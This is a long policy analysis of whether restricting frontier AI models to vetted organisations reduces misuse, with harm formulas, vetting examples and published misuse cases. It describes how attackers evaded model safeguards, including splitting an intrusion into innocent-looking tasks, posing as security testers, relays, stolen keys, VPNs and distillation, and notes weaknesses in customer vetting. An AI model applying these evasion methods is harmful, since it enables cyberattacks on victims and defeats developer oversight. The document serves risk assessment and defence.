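# Does enterprise-only access lower the risk that frontier AI models are misused?

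## What is enterprise-only access, and who gets in?

Enterprise-only access means offering an artificial intelligence (AI) model only to organisations that its developer has approved. Two American developers, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), adopted versions of it in 2026 for some of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their stated reason was the risk of misuse, which means deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack, a fraud or work on a weapon. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software is as useful to the bank's security team as to a thief, so the developers restricted who could use such models.

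"Enterprise-only access" is a loose name, because individuals can sometimes apply too. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a model to about fifty organisations. By December, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use its successors. To estimate how much harm these restrictions prevent, we first need to know what each developer withheld and from whom.

### How people reach a model, and how a developer cuts them off

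Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests and receive answers. People can use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. Programmers can connect other software to it through an application programming interface (API), using an API key, a secret string that gives the software access and identifies the account to bill. Companies can also buy access from a cloud reseller they already use. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that eligible customers of Amazon's cloud could use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

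The developer of a hosted model can end access at any moment, because every request goes to a machine that someone else controls and not to the user's own. Anthropic did so in June, when it switched off two models for all users after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model unsupervised. Nobody can then withdraw the copies people already have. Enterprise-only access can therefore restrict only hosted models.

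Hosting also lets the developer apply safeguards, meaning the refusals, automated filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what users can do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training a model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and adding a second layer of classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor traffic for suspicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's leading public model, a flagged question about cybersecurity or biology usually goes to an older, less capable model instead.

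Monitoring depends on records, and Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and answers for 30 days by default. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer stores neither. This suits customers with confidential data but leaves the developer with less to inspect afterwards. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated checks on records held in the customer's own infrastructure.

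All of these controls apply to accounts, but the person using an account may not be the one the developer intended. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access through an approved organisation, may use the model for private purposes. A thief may copy an API key. A relay is an unauthorised service that buys or steals model access and resells it, often to people the developer would have turned away. Diversion is the broader term for a product passing from an approved buyer to someone the seller would have refused. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer some of the stronger model's ability to a model the developer doesn't control. A refused user may also turn to a substitute, the best other model or tool available to them. If the attack then goes ahead with the substitute, the result is displacement, meaning the restriction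 has changed how the harm occurs without preventing it.

### Four arrangements under one name

News coverage and company announcements tend to run together four ways of restricting a model, and they keep out quite different people.

The loosest form of enterprise-only access is sale by business contract, where any company that signs up gets the product but consumers do not. Since August 21, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run the restricted Claude Mythos 5 model over their own code to look for security flaws. A contract identifies the customer but reveals little about what they intend to do. Anthropic dealt with that by not letting customers type instructions to Mythos. They pick a body of code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest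 behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. That seems right, so the form of the product can matter as much as who buys it.

In a chosen-partner programme, the developer gives access to a few organisations it selects, usually ones whose software many others depend on, while everyone else waits for access. This excludes almost all potential attackers, but also almost all defenders.

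Anyone, including individuals, may apply for verified tiers. This is tiered access, in which the developer gives users different abilities or fewer refusals depending on how thoroughly it has verified them. It depends on customer vetting, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the model for, before and during access.

Finally, a government could approve the list of customers, so that officials make the final decision instead of the seller. Among the two companies' programmes, Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's verification scheme, comes closest to this. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, the company reviews every applicant for that tier in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The phrase doesn't make clear whether officials can veto an applicant or only give advice.

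### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners it had chosen. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on April 7, lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven were three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

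Anthropic said it held the model back because, in a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people less careful with them, and wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first.

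On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined. In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By its own account, then, the restriction was a way to give defenders more time, and it should be judged by how they used that time.

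In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. The two models were identical apart from the limits on the public version, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* Fable 5's filters were probably strong but crude, which would reconcile the release with the earlier statement. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be turned away. Axios also pointed out that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most alarming models while they considered selling shares to the public.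 The safety motive may still be real, but the commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own descriptions.

On October 6 Anthropic turned to verified tiers. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then loosened the safeguards only on lesser models, now includes Mythos models at every level:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
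- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Up to 75 people in each can use it.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with at most 25 users per organisation. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

Some applicants will fail for reasons that have little to do with their own intentions. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

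### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, an identity-based scheme, on February 5, two months before Glasswing and from a different premise. OpenAI argued that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can read the same whether it comes from a programmer who means to fix them or an attacker who means to exploit them. Filters strict enough to stop attackers had been obstructing programmers too, and knowing who is asking helps to tell them apart. OpenAI also expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, which in its view made it more urgent to equip defenders.

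In April OpenAI announced that it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Mythos Preview, which roughly 40 organisations were then getting. The difference was real but smaller than the remark suggested, because OpenAI's most permissive model also went first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up by April 16, and five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners.

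That model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a less restrictive version of an existing model, and so was its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. In the post's example, GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards declined to write a working demonstration of a published flaw and offered defensive material instead. For a verified user, it wrote the attack code and a vulnerable test server. It still declined when the verified user asked it to try the attack on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool to do it.

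OpenAI has since folded these tiers into Daybreak, a broader security initiative that CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called more open than Mythos but still carefully gated. Since August 10 it has had two levels, both open to approved individuals as well as organisations. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to the specially trained cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

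| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters barely changed the result, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Nearly all of the difference came from retraining. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures compliance rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. A Daybreak Red account therefore mostly provides a model that is more willing to comply, not one that is more skilled. A criminal who obtained an account would gain much the same thing as someone who found a way past the public model's refusals.

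OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It claims that they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" when combined with the other safeguards, but gives no figure for the reduction.

### GPT-Rosalind

Access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, comes closest to being literally enterprise-only. OpenAI launched it on April 16 for qualified business customers in the United States, and Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users in a secure setting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). These conditions reflect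 the fear that such a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter control of the biological data used in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI later opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide and ended its preview on September 11. Qualified laboratories no longer need an Enterprise account, because OpenAI will run a workspace for them. But OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not include access.

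On OpenAI's measures, the updated GPT‑Rosalind was modestly better than GPT-5.5, which the public could buy. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports scores of 27.5% against 25.1% on a medicinal chemistry test, and 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about real laboratory procedures. These tests measure how useful the models are to honest scientists, but not how much either would help a poisoner or how often each would refuse to do so.

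### What remains restricted in December 2026

| Restricted model | Who can use it | What the public can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Verified individuals at the lowest tier; organisations at all three | Claude Fable 5.2, with filters on cybersecurity and biology |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Individuals and organisations approved for Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards |
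| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations only | OpenAI's general models, with a free life sciences plugin |

A model's capability alone does not determine which column it falls into. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still put Astra on general sale, with stronger safeguards. Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the full cyber abilities went only to a small group of testers at launch, including the US government. Glasswing's members had about nine weeks with a Mythos model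 before the public could buy one of the same class in any form. Astra's head start was a matter of days, after which preventing misuse depended on the safeguards.

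## How could limiting customers reduce harm, and by how much?

A frontier model adds to harm only if someone who wants to do damage gets access to it and can do more with it than with any other available tool. The attack must also succeed and cause the victim a loss. Enterprise-only access limits who can use the model. It doesn't change people's intentions or fix the victim's software, though early access may help defenders fix it.

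Harm occurs only if every link holds, so an estimate of damage has to multiply the chances of each. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that traditional cybersecurity risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact for this reason, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. They used addition to score 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to identify the accounts that defenders should worry about, and finished malware is worrying even before it has a victim. But they accept that such a score can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

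### A formula for harm avoided

Take a group of N people who would misuse a model if they could. Each has a chance p of getting access if the developer sells to everyone, and a smaller chance q if it sells only to approved organisations. An attack succeeds with probability s if the attacker has the model, and t if they have to make do with the best substitute. A successful attack costs its victims L. Those without the model go ahead with the substitute, so the expected harm under open release is:

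N × [p × s + (1 − p) × t] × L

Putting q in place of p gives the expected harm under restriction. When we subtract one from the other, the damage that people would have done anyway cancels out, which leaves:

**Harm avoided = N × (p − q) × (s − t) × L**

The total is the sum of this quantity over every group of would-be misusers. The term p − q measures how many people the restriction keeps out, and s − t measures how much the model would have raised their chances of success. If a free model would serve these misusers equally well, a developer could reduce q to zero and still prevent no harm.

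Groups need separate treatment because they differ so much in size, skill and persistence. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| | Petty criminals | State teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misusers (N) | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance of access, open release (p) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Chance of access, restricted release (q) | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Added chance of success (s − t) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
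| Loss per success (L) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Harm the model adds, open release | $5 million | $95 million |
| Harm the model adds, restricted release | $0.2 million | $60 million |

The restriction cuts the harm that the model adds from $100 million to $60.2 million. Nearly nine-tenths of that reduction comes from keeping out seven state teams. The restriction also keeps out 4,800 petty criminals, cutting that group's access by 96%, but this accounts for only $4.8 million of the reduction.

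The example so far assumes that all customers use the same product, but approved customers often get a version that refuses less. If that version doubles s − t for both groups, harm under restriction is $120.4 million, more than if the more cautious version were sold to everybody. Restriction no longer reduces harm once the approved version raises s − t by about two-thirds. An increase that large is plausible, given how many more offensive requests OpenAI's approved cyber model completed than its public one, although completing a request falls far short of completing an attack.

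Anthropic and OpenAI now sell a filtered model to the public and a more permissive one to approved users. In the example, this combination produces about $163 million of harm, because the 12 state teams that pass vetting use the permissive version and nearly all the others buy the public one. That is more than the $100 million from selling only the filtered version, but less than the $200 million from selling the permissive version to everyone. Whether vetting reduces harm therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it. The formula also leaves out any benefit to defenders, whom the permissive version is meant to help.

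It also assumes that, within a group, a person's chance of getting access is unrelated to how dangerous they are. This is doubtful, because the 200 petty criminals who still get in are probably the most persistent and best organised of the 10,000. The true saving from that group would therefore be smaller than $4.8 million.

### How much do models add?

Developers' own reports offer some evidence on s − t. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) drew on more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. It concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (July 2026) compared abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reached much the same view. But it also cites a case from that month, JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware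 operation that a language model carried out entirely.

An attacker who works ten times as fast can try ten times as many targets, so s and t are better read as the number of successful attacks a person can expect to carry out than as the odds that a single attack succeeds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) pursued 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. None of the operations in the report relied on a technique wholly new to defenders, but the amount of labour they took had changed. s − t depends on how many of the 14 the hacktivist would have got inside with a weaker model, which nobody knows.

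Anthropic also argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. If this is right, the example above underestimates how much harm the restriction prevents. If the petty criminals' s − t is 0.02 instead of 0.001, the harm is $195 million under open release and $64 million under restriction. The restriction then prevents two-thirds of the harm instead of two-fifths, because it's much better at stopping petty criminals than state teams.

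The banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied offer some support for this. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, and an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the scores measure how alarming an account looked rather than what its victims lost. Still, a developer that assumes only state teams matter could be making a serious mistake.

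Restricting one model may also remove only one of several tools that an operation uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different stages of an operation.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the best-known case of misuse in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

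The group had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

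To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. On a service open to the public, they could claim this without giving any evidence. A developer that vets its customers could have asked for company records, named staff and proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test. A state can produce such evidence, or borrow it from a real firm, but this takes time and might expose the operation. Anthropic doesn't state what kind of accounts the group held. My best guess from this case is that q in the formula would be well below p but well above zero.

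Watching what customers ask for wouldn't necessarily have singled out the group either. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 distinct attack techniques, and dozens of accounts they rated medium risk each used about as many. The group stood out for how it linked the techniques together.

### How other misusers got in

The published misuse cases from 2025 and 2026 can be grouped by how the misuser reached the model, and enterprise-only access would have affected these groups very differently.

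| Route to the model | Published examples | What a corporate gate would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Iranian malware developer; Bangladeshi fake-news producer; OpenAI's phishing and malware cases | Stopped most of them |
| False businesses and relays | Dating-app fraud; virus research through resellers; copying of Claude by Chinese AI labs | Stopped those that vetting exposed |
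| Real businesses with a harmful purpose | French advertising agency; Istanbul technology company; surveillance vendor | Admitted them, unless vetting covered purpose |
| Stolen keys | Data thieves; the French-speaking hacktivist; attackers of AI vendors | Failed to stop them, but left fewer keys to steal |
| Insider at an honest customer | None | Failed to stop them |
| Unknown | The 2025 espionage campaign | Unclear |

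The case for enterprise-only access is clearest for misuse through ordinary accounts, because few of the people in the following cases could have passed as an established company. Anthropic describes an Iranian who used free accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user broke the work into innocent-looking pieces. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news in batches. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of malware projects to a Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that helped with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. The influence campaign in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also ran through ChatGPT accounts.

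A consultant in Mali, an ordinary subscriber, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. This consultant might have qualified for enterprise access. Someone with a government client could probably have supplied an official letter, and a reviewer would then have had to decide whether that client was acceptable.

Real companies are even harder to screen out, because they would pass a check that a business exists. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency. The agency had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic also linked a technology company in Istanbul to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which had around a thousand fake social media accounts. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts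 by private companies around the world to extract the abilities of its models. To keep such companies out, a provider would have had to ask what they intended to do and have some way of testing their answers.

Other misusers hid behind intermediaries. A Chinese app studio reached Claude through relays and used it to run over 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. These personalities talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, used relays and a zero-data-retention service to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. One of its users asked for help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Google has also described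 attackers who use intermediary software and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models. For people like this, q depends on both the outcome of their first application and how often they can try again.

Stolen keys get around customer restrictions because the developer has already approved the customers they belong to. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But the same report also contains the best single piece of evidence for restricting access. A Russian-speaking group that had stolen keys from an AI vendor wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access, none of which worked.

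Anthropic's September report describes no case in which an employee of an honest customer misused the company's access. That is only weak evidence that such people don't exist, because their requests come from a reputable company's account and resemble ordinary work, and their employers may prefer to deal with them quietly. Outsiders may also try to become insiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* from June 2025 describes suspected schemes to get IT workers hired by deception, and anyone hired this way would have a genuine employee's login.

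### Why the cases can't give a percentage

The table can't show what share of misuse enterprise-only access prevents, because its cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they probably overrepresent spies and underrepresent ordinary fraudsters. Guru and colleagues likewise selected their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones, because those had enough detail to classify. Both samples contain only people whom the developer caught, and a developer sees the least activity where customers have zero data retention.

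A more serious problem is that nearly all of these people were trying to reach models on public sale. Someone who can open a free account has little reason to set up a company or bribe an employee. If the developer closed the free accounts, some of these people would give up and others would try a harder route further down the table. The number of ordinary-account cases is therefore an upper limit on what enterprise-only access would have stopped, even before accounting for people who would switch to substitute models.

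Regional restrictions offer a rough test of this. Anthropic already refuses users in China, Russia and Iran, a simple kind of customer restriction. Yet eight of the ten surveillance cases in its September report involve actors tied to China or Iran, and five of the six weapons cases came from China or Russia. Some of them used virtual private networks or rented servers to get around the restriction. So for state-linked groups facing a location check, q is clearly above zero. How far above is unknown, because there is no record of the people who gave up. Checks on a company's owners are also much harder to evade than checks on an internet address.

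The restricted models' record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models and no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If customer restriction explained this, we would expect more misuse of Fable, the version on general sale since June. But the only case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was by Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, which tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and then switched to models whose protections it judged weaker. Safeguards may therefore explain much of the record. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, so some misuse may not have come to light yet.

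Biology provides a better argument for checking customers. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, and its filters mostly let them continue, because the same work could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't identify a user's intentions in such cases, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. This is a good reason to think that filters are insufficient, but vetting might not be sufficient either, since both researchers apparently had the backing of real institutions.

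### What the developers' safety frameworks leave out

Readers might look for the missing numbers in the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

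Their standard is close to the formula above. A company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then set a required level of protection and show, using a model of how the harm would occur, why this keeps the remaining risk below the limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. None published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Readers of these documents can learn that a company plans to control access, but not how much harm should remain afterwards, so they can't judge whether the controls are enough.

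The low scores don't prove that the companies lack such estimates. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company may privately do more or less than it promises. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Proposals for tiered access have a similar gap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want to reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations, but concede that this wouldn't eliminate misuse. They base their case on the control a developer keeps over a hosted model. They want an independent body to certify each system's tier, because no outsider verifies the decision when developers make it themselves.

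Developers could measure some of the terms. A company could pay testers to apply under false identities and count how many were approved. The testers could range from one person with a rented website to a well-funded team with a registered business. The company could also give some testers the restricted model and others the best substitute, then compare how often each group broke into the same practice network. These trials would underestimate what a real intelligence service could do, because it has more money and patience than any tester. This matters because state teams did most of the damage in the worked example.

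## Can a provider tell a safe corporate customer from a dangerous one?

A developer that vets its customers can usually identify an applicant. It is harder to find out who controls the applicant, and harder still to find out how they will use the model. No AI developer appears to have published a test of its vetting, so the best evidence on q, the chance that a misuser gets in under restricted access, comes from other fields. Researchers and government investigators have posed as customers of company-formation agents, nuclear licensing offices and DNA suppliers, and in each field at least one was willing to supply them.

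### What each check can reveal

Vetting normally starts with identity documents. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program need a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. The company Persona carries out Anthropic's identity checks, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, and also checks businesses for OpenAI. These checks can expose a forged or borrowed document and give the developer a name to ban, but they won't expose a real person who is secretly acting for someone else.

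Organisations must also give Anthropic their legal name, address and business registration number. A reviewer can look these up and reject a company that doesn't exist. But *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone can create a shell company, one with no real business, in hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. A registration number is therefore weak evidence that a customer runs a real business.

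To learn who is behind a company, the reviewer has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Company registers used to record at best the legal owner, who may be a nominee standing in for the real one. Britain and the European Union then created public registers of beneficial owners, but when Findley and colleagues wrote, nobody verified the entries. The British register listed one owner as "Mr Jesus Christ", living in "Heaven". An ownership check therefore reveals much more if the reviewer demands proof instead of relying on the register.

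Once reviewers have names, they can quickly compare them with sanctions lists, which name people and firms that governments bar others from doing business with. A confirmed match is enough to reject an applicant, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety, because a company formed last month isn't on any list and people who need a nominee choose one who isn't listed. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's instructions to applicants mention owners or sanctions lists. Both companies may well check them, as commercial business checks commonly do, but outsiders can't tell how far up a chain of owners they look.

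Only the stated use directly concerns an applicant's intentions, and the developer depends on the applicant's own account of it. Anthropic asks security teams what they do and how they will use Claude. OpenAI asks for a professional use case and whether the work supports a government. A reviewer can catch a story that doesn't fit the company, such as a catering firm that wants to write attack code, but a plausible lie is easy to make up. Anthropic also wants in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but no document can prove that this will happen in future tests.

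References and credentials are harder to fake. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic will consider a testing firm that has a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- two or more testers with certificates in offensive security
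- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers links that its reviewers can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These requirements would probably stop most petty criminals. But they mainly show that an applicant is competent, and a hostile intelligence service has competent people who could earn a legitimate CVE credit by finding and reporting a flaw.

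Even a correct approval can go out of date, because companies change hands and take on new business. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. For individual users, OpenAI requires a physical security key and may withdraw access from an account that no longer has one. The key requirement helps against stolen accounts but does not detect a change of owner or purpose. Neither company's instructions give a timetable for rechecking ownership or purpose.

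OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic about what it wants from organisations. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, and then internal checks of eligibility and suitability. OpenAI doesn't publish the content of those internal checks, but it lists some of the factors it weighs, including the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It no longer takes applications from individuals for Daybreak Red, the tier with the specialised cyber models, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

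### A screening example

Suppose that 10,000 organisations apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuse 5% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its error rates.

| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants | 10 | 90 | 100 |
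| Honest applicants | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |

This vetting cuts the share of dangerous customers from one in 100 to about one in 940. But the reviewers also refuse 495 honest organisations while stopping 90 dangerous ones, so only 15% of refusals are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants were dangerous, the same reviewers would stop nine of them and refuse about 500 honest applicants, or 55 for every dangerous one stopped.

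A hospital or software firm that is refused has to make do with the developer's public models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work. The developer could refuse fewer honest applicants by accepting weaker evidence, but it would then admit more dangerous ones too.

The example also assumes that everyone applies once, but Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt gave a dangerous applicant a fresh 10% chance, 27 of the 100 would be admitted by the third attempt and 65 by the tenth. Retrying would help honest applicants even more, and about one of the 495 would still be without access after three attempts. In practice, attempts aren't independent. A reviewer may recognise a returning name, and an honest firm that lacks a certificate will keep failing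 until it gets one. But a dishonest applicant can come back under a new company name, with a better idea of what to put on the form.

### Investigators who posed as customers

The largest experiment relevant to whether 90% is a realistic catch rate tested businesses that set up and sell companies. International rules require these agents to be able to trace each company to its real owner. In 2010 and 2011, Findley and colleagues sent 7,146 requests to 3,773 agents under the names of 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant asked what identity documents the agent needed and said they wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep matters confidential. The researchers disguised where the emails came from and left at least three months between approaches to the same agent.

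| Response | Requests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 |
| Refusal | 747 |
| Offer that required photo identification | 1,418 |
| Offer that required no identification | 616 |

Of the replies from agents, 22% were offers of a company with no identification required. Under 9% of all requests led to such an offer, so more than nine in ten failed. This is about as good as the invented reviewers above, but it gave little protection, because a criminal needed to write to only 11 agents on average to get an offer. A high refusal rate at each seller doesn't keep people out if they can easily try many sellers.

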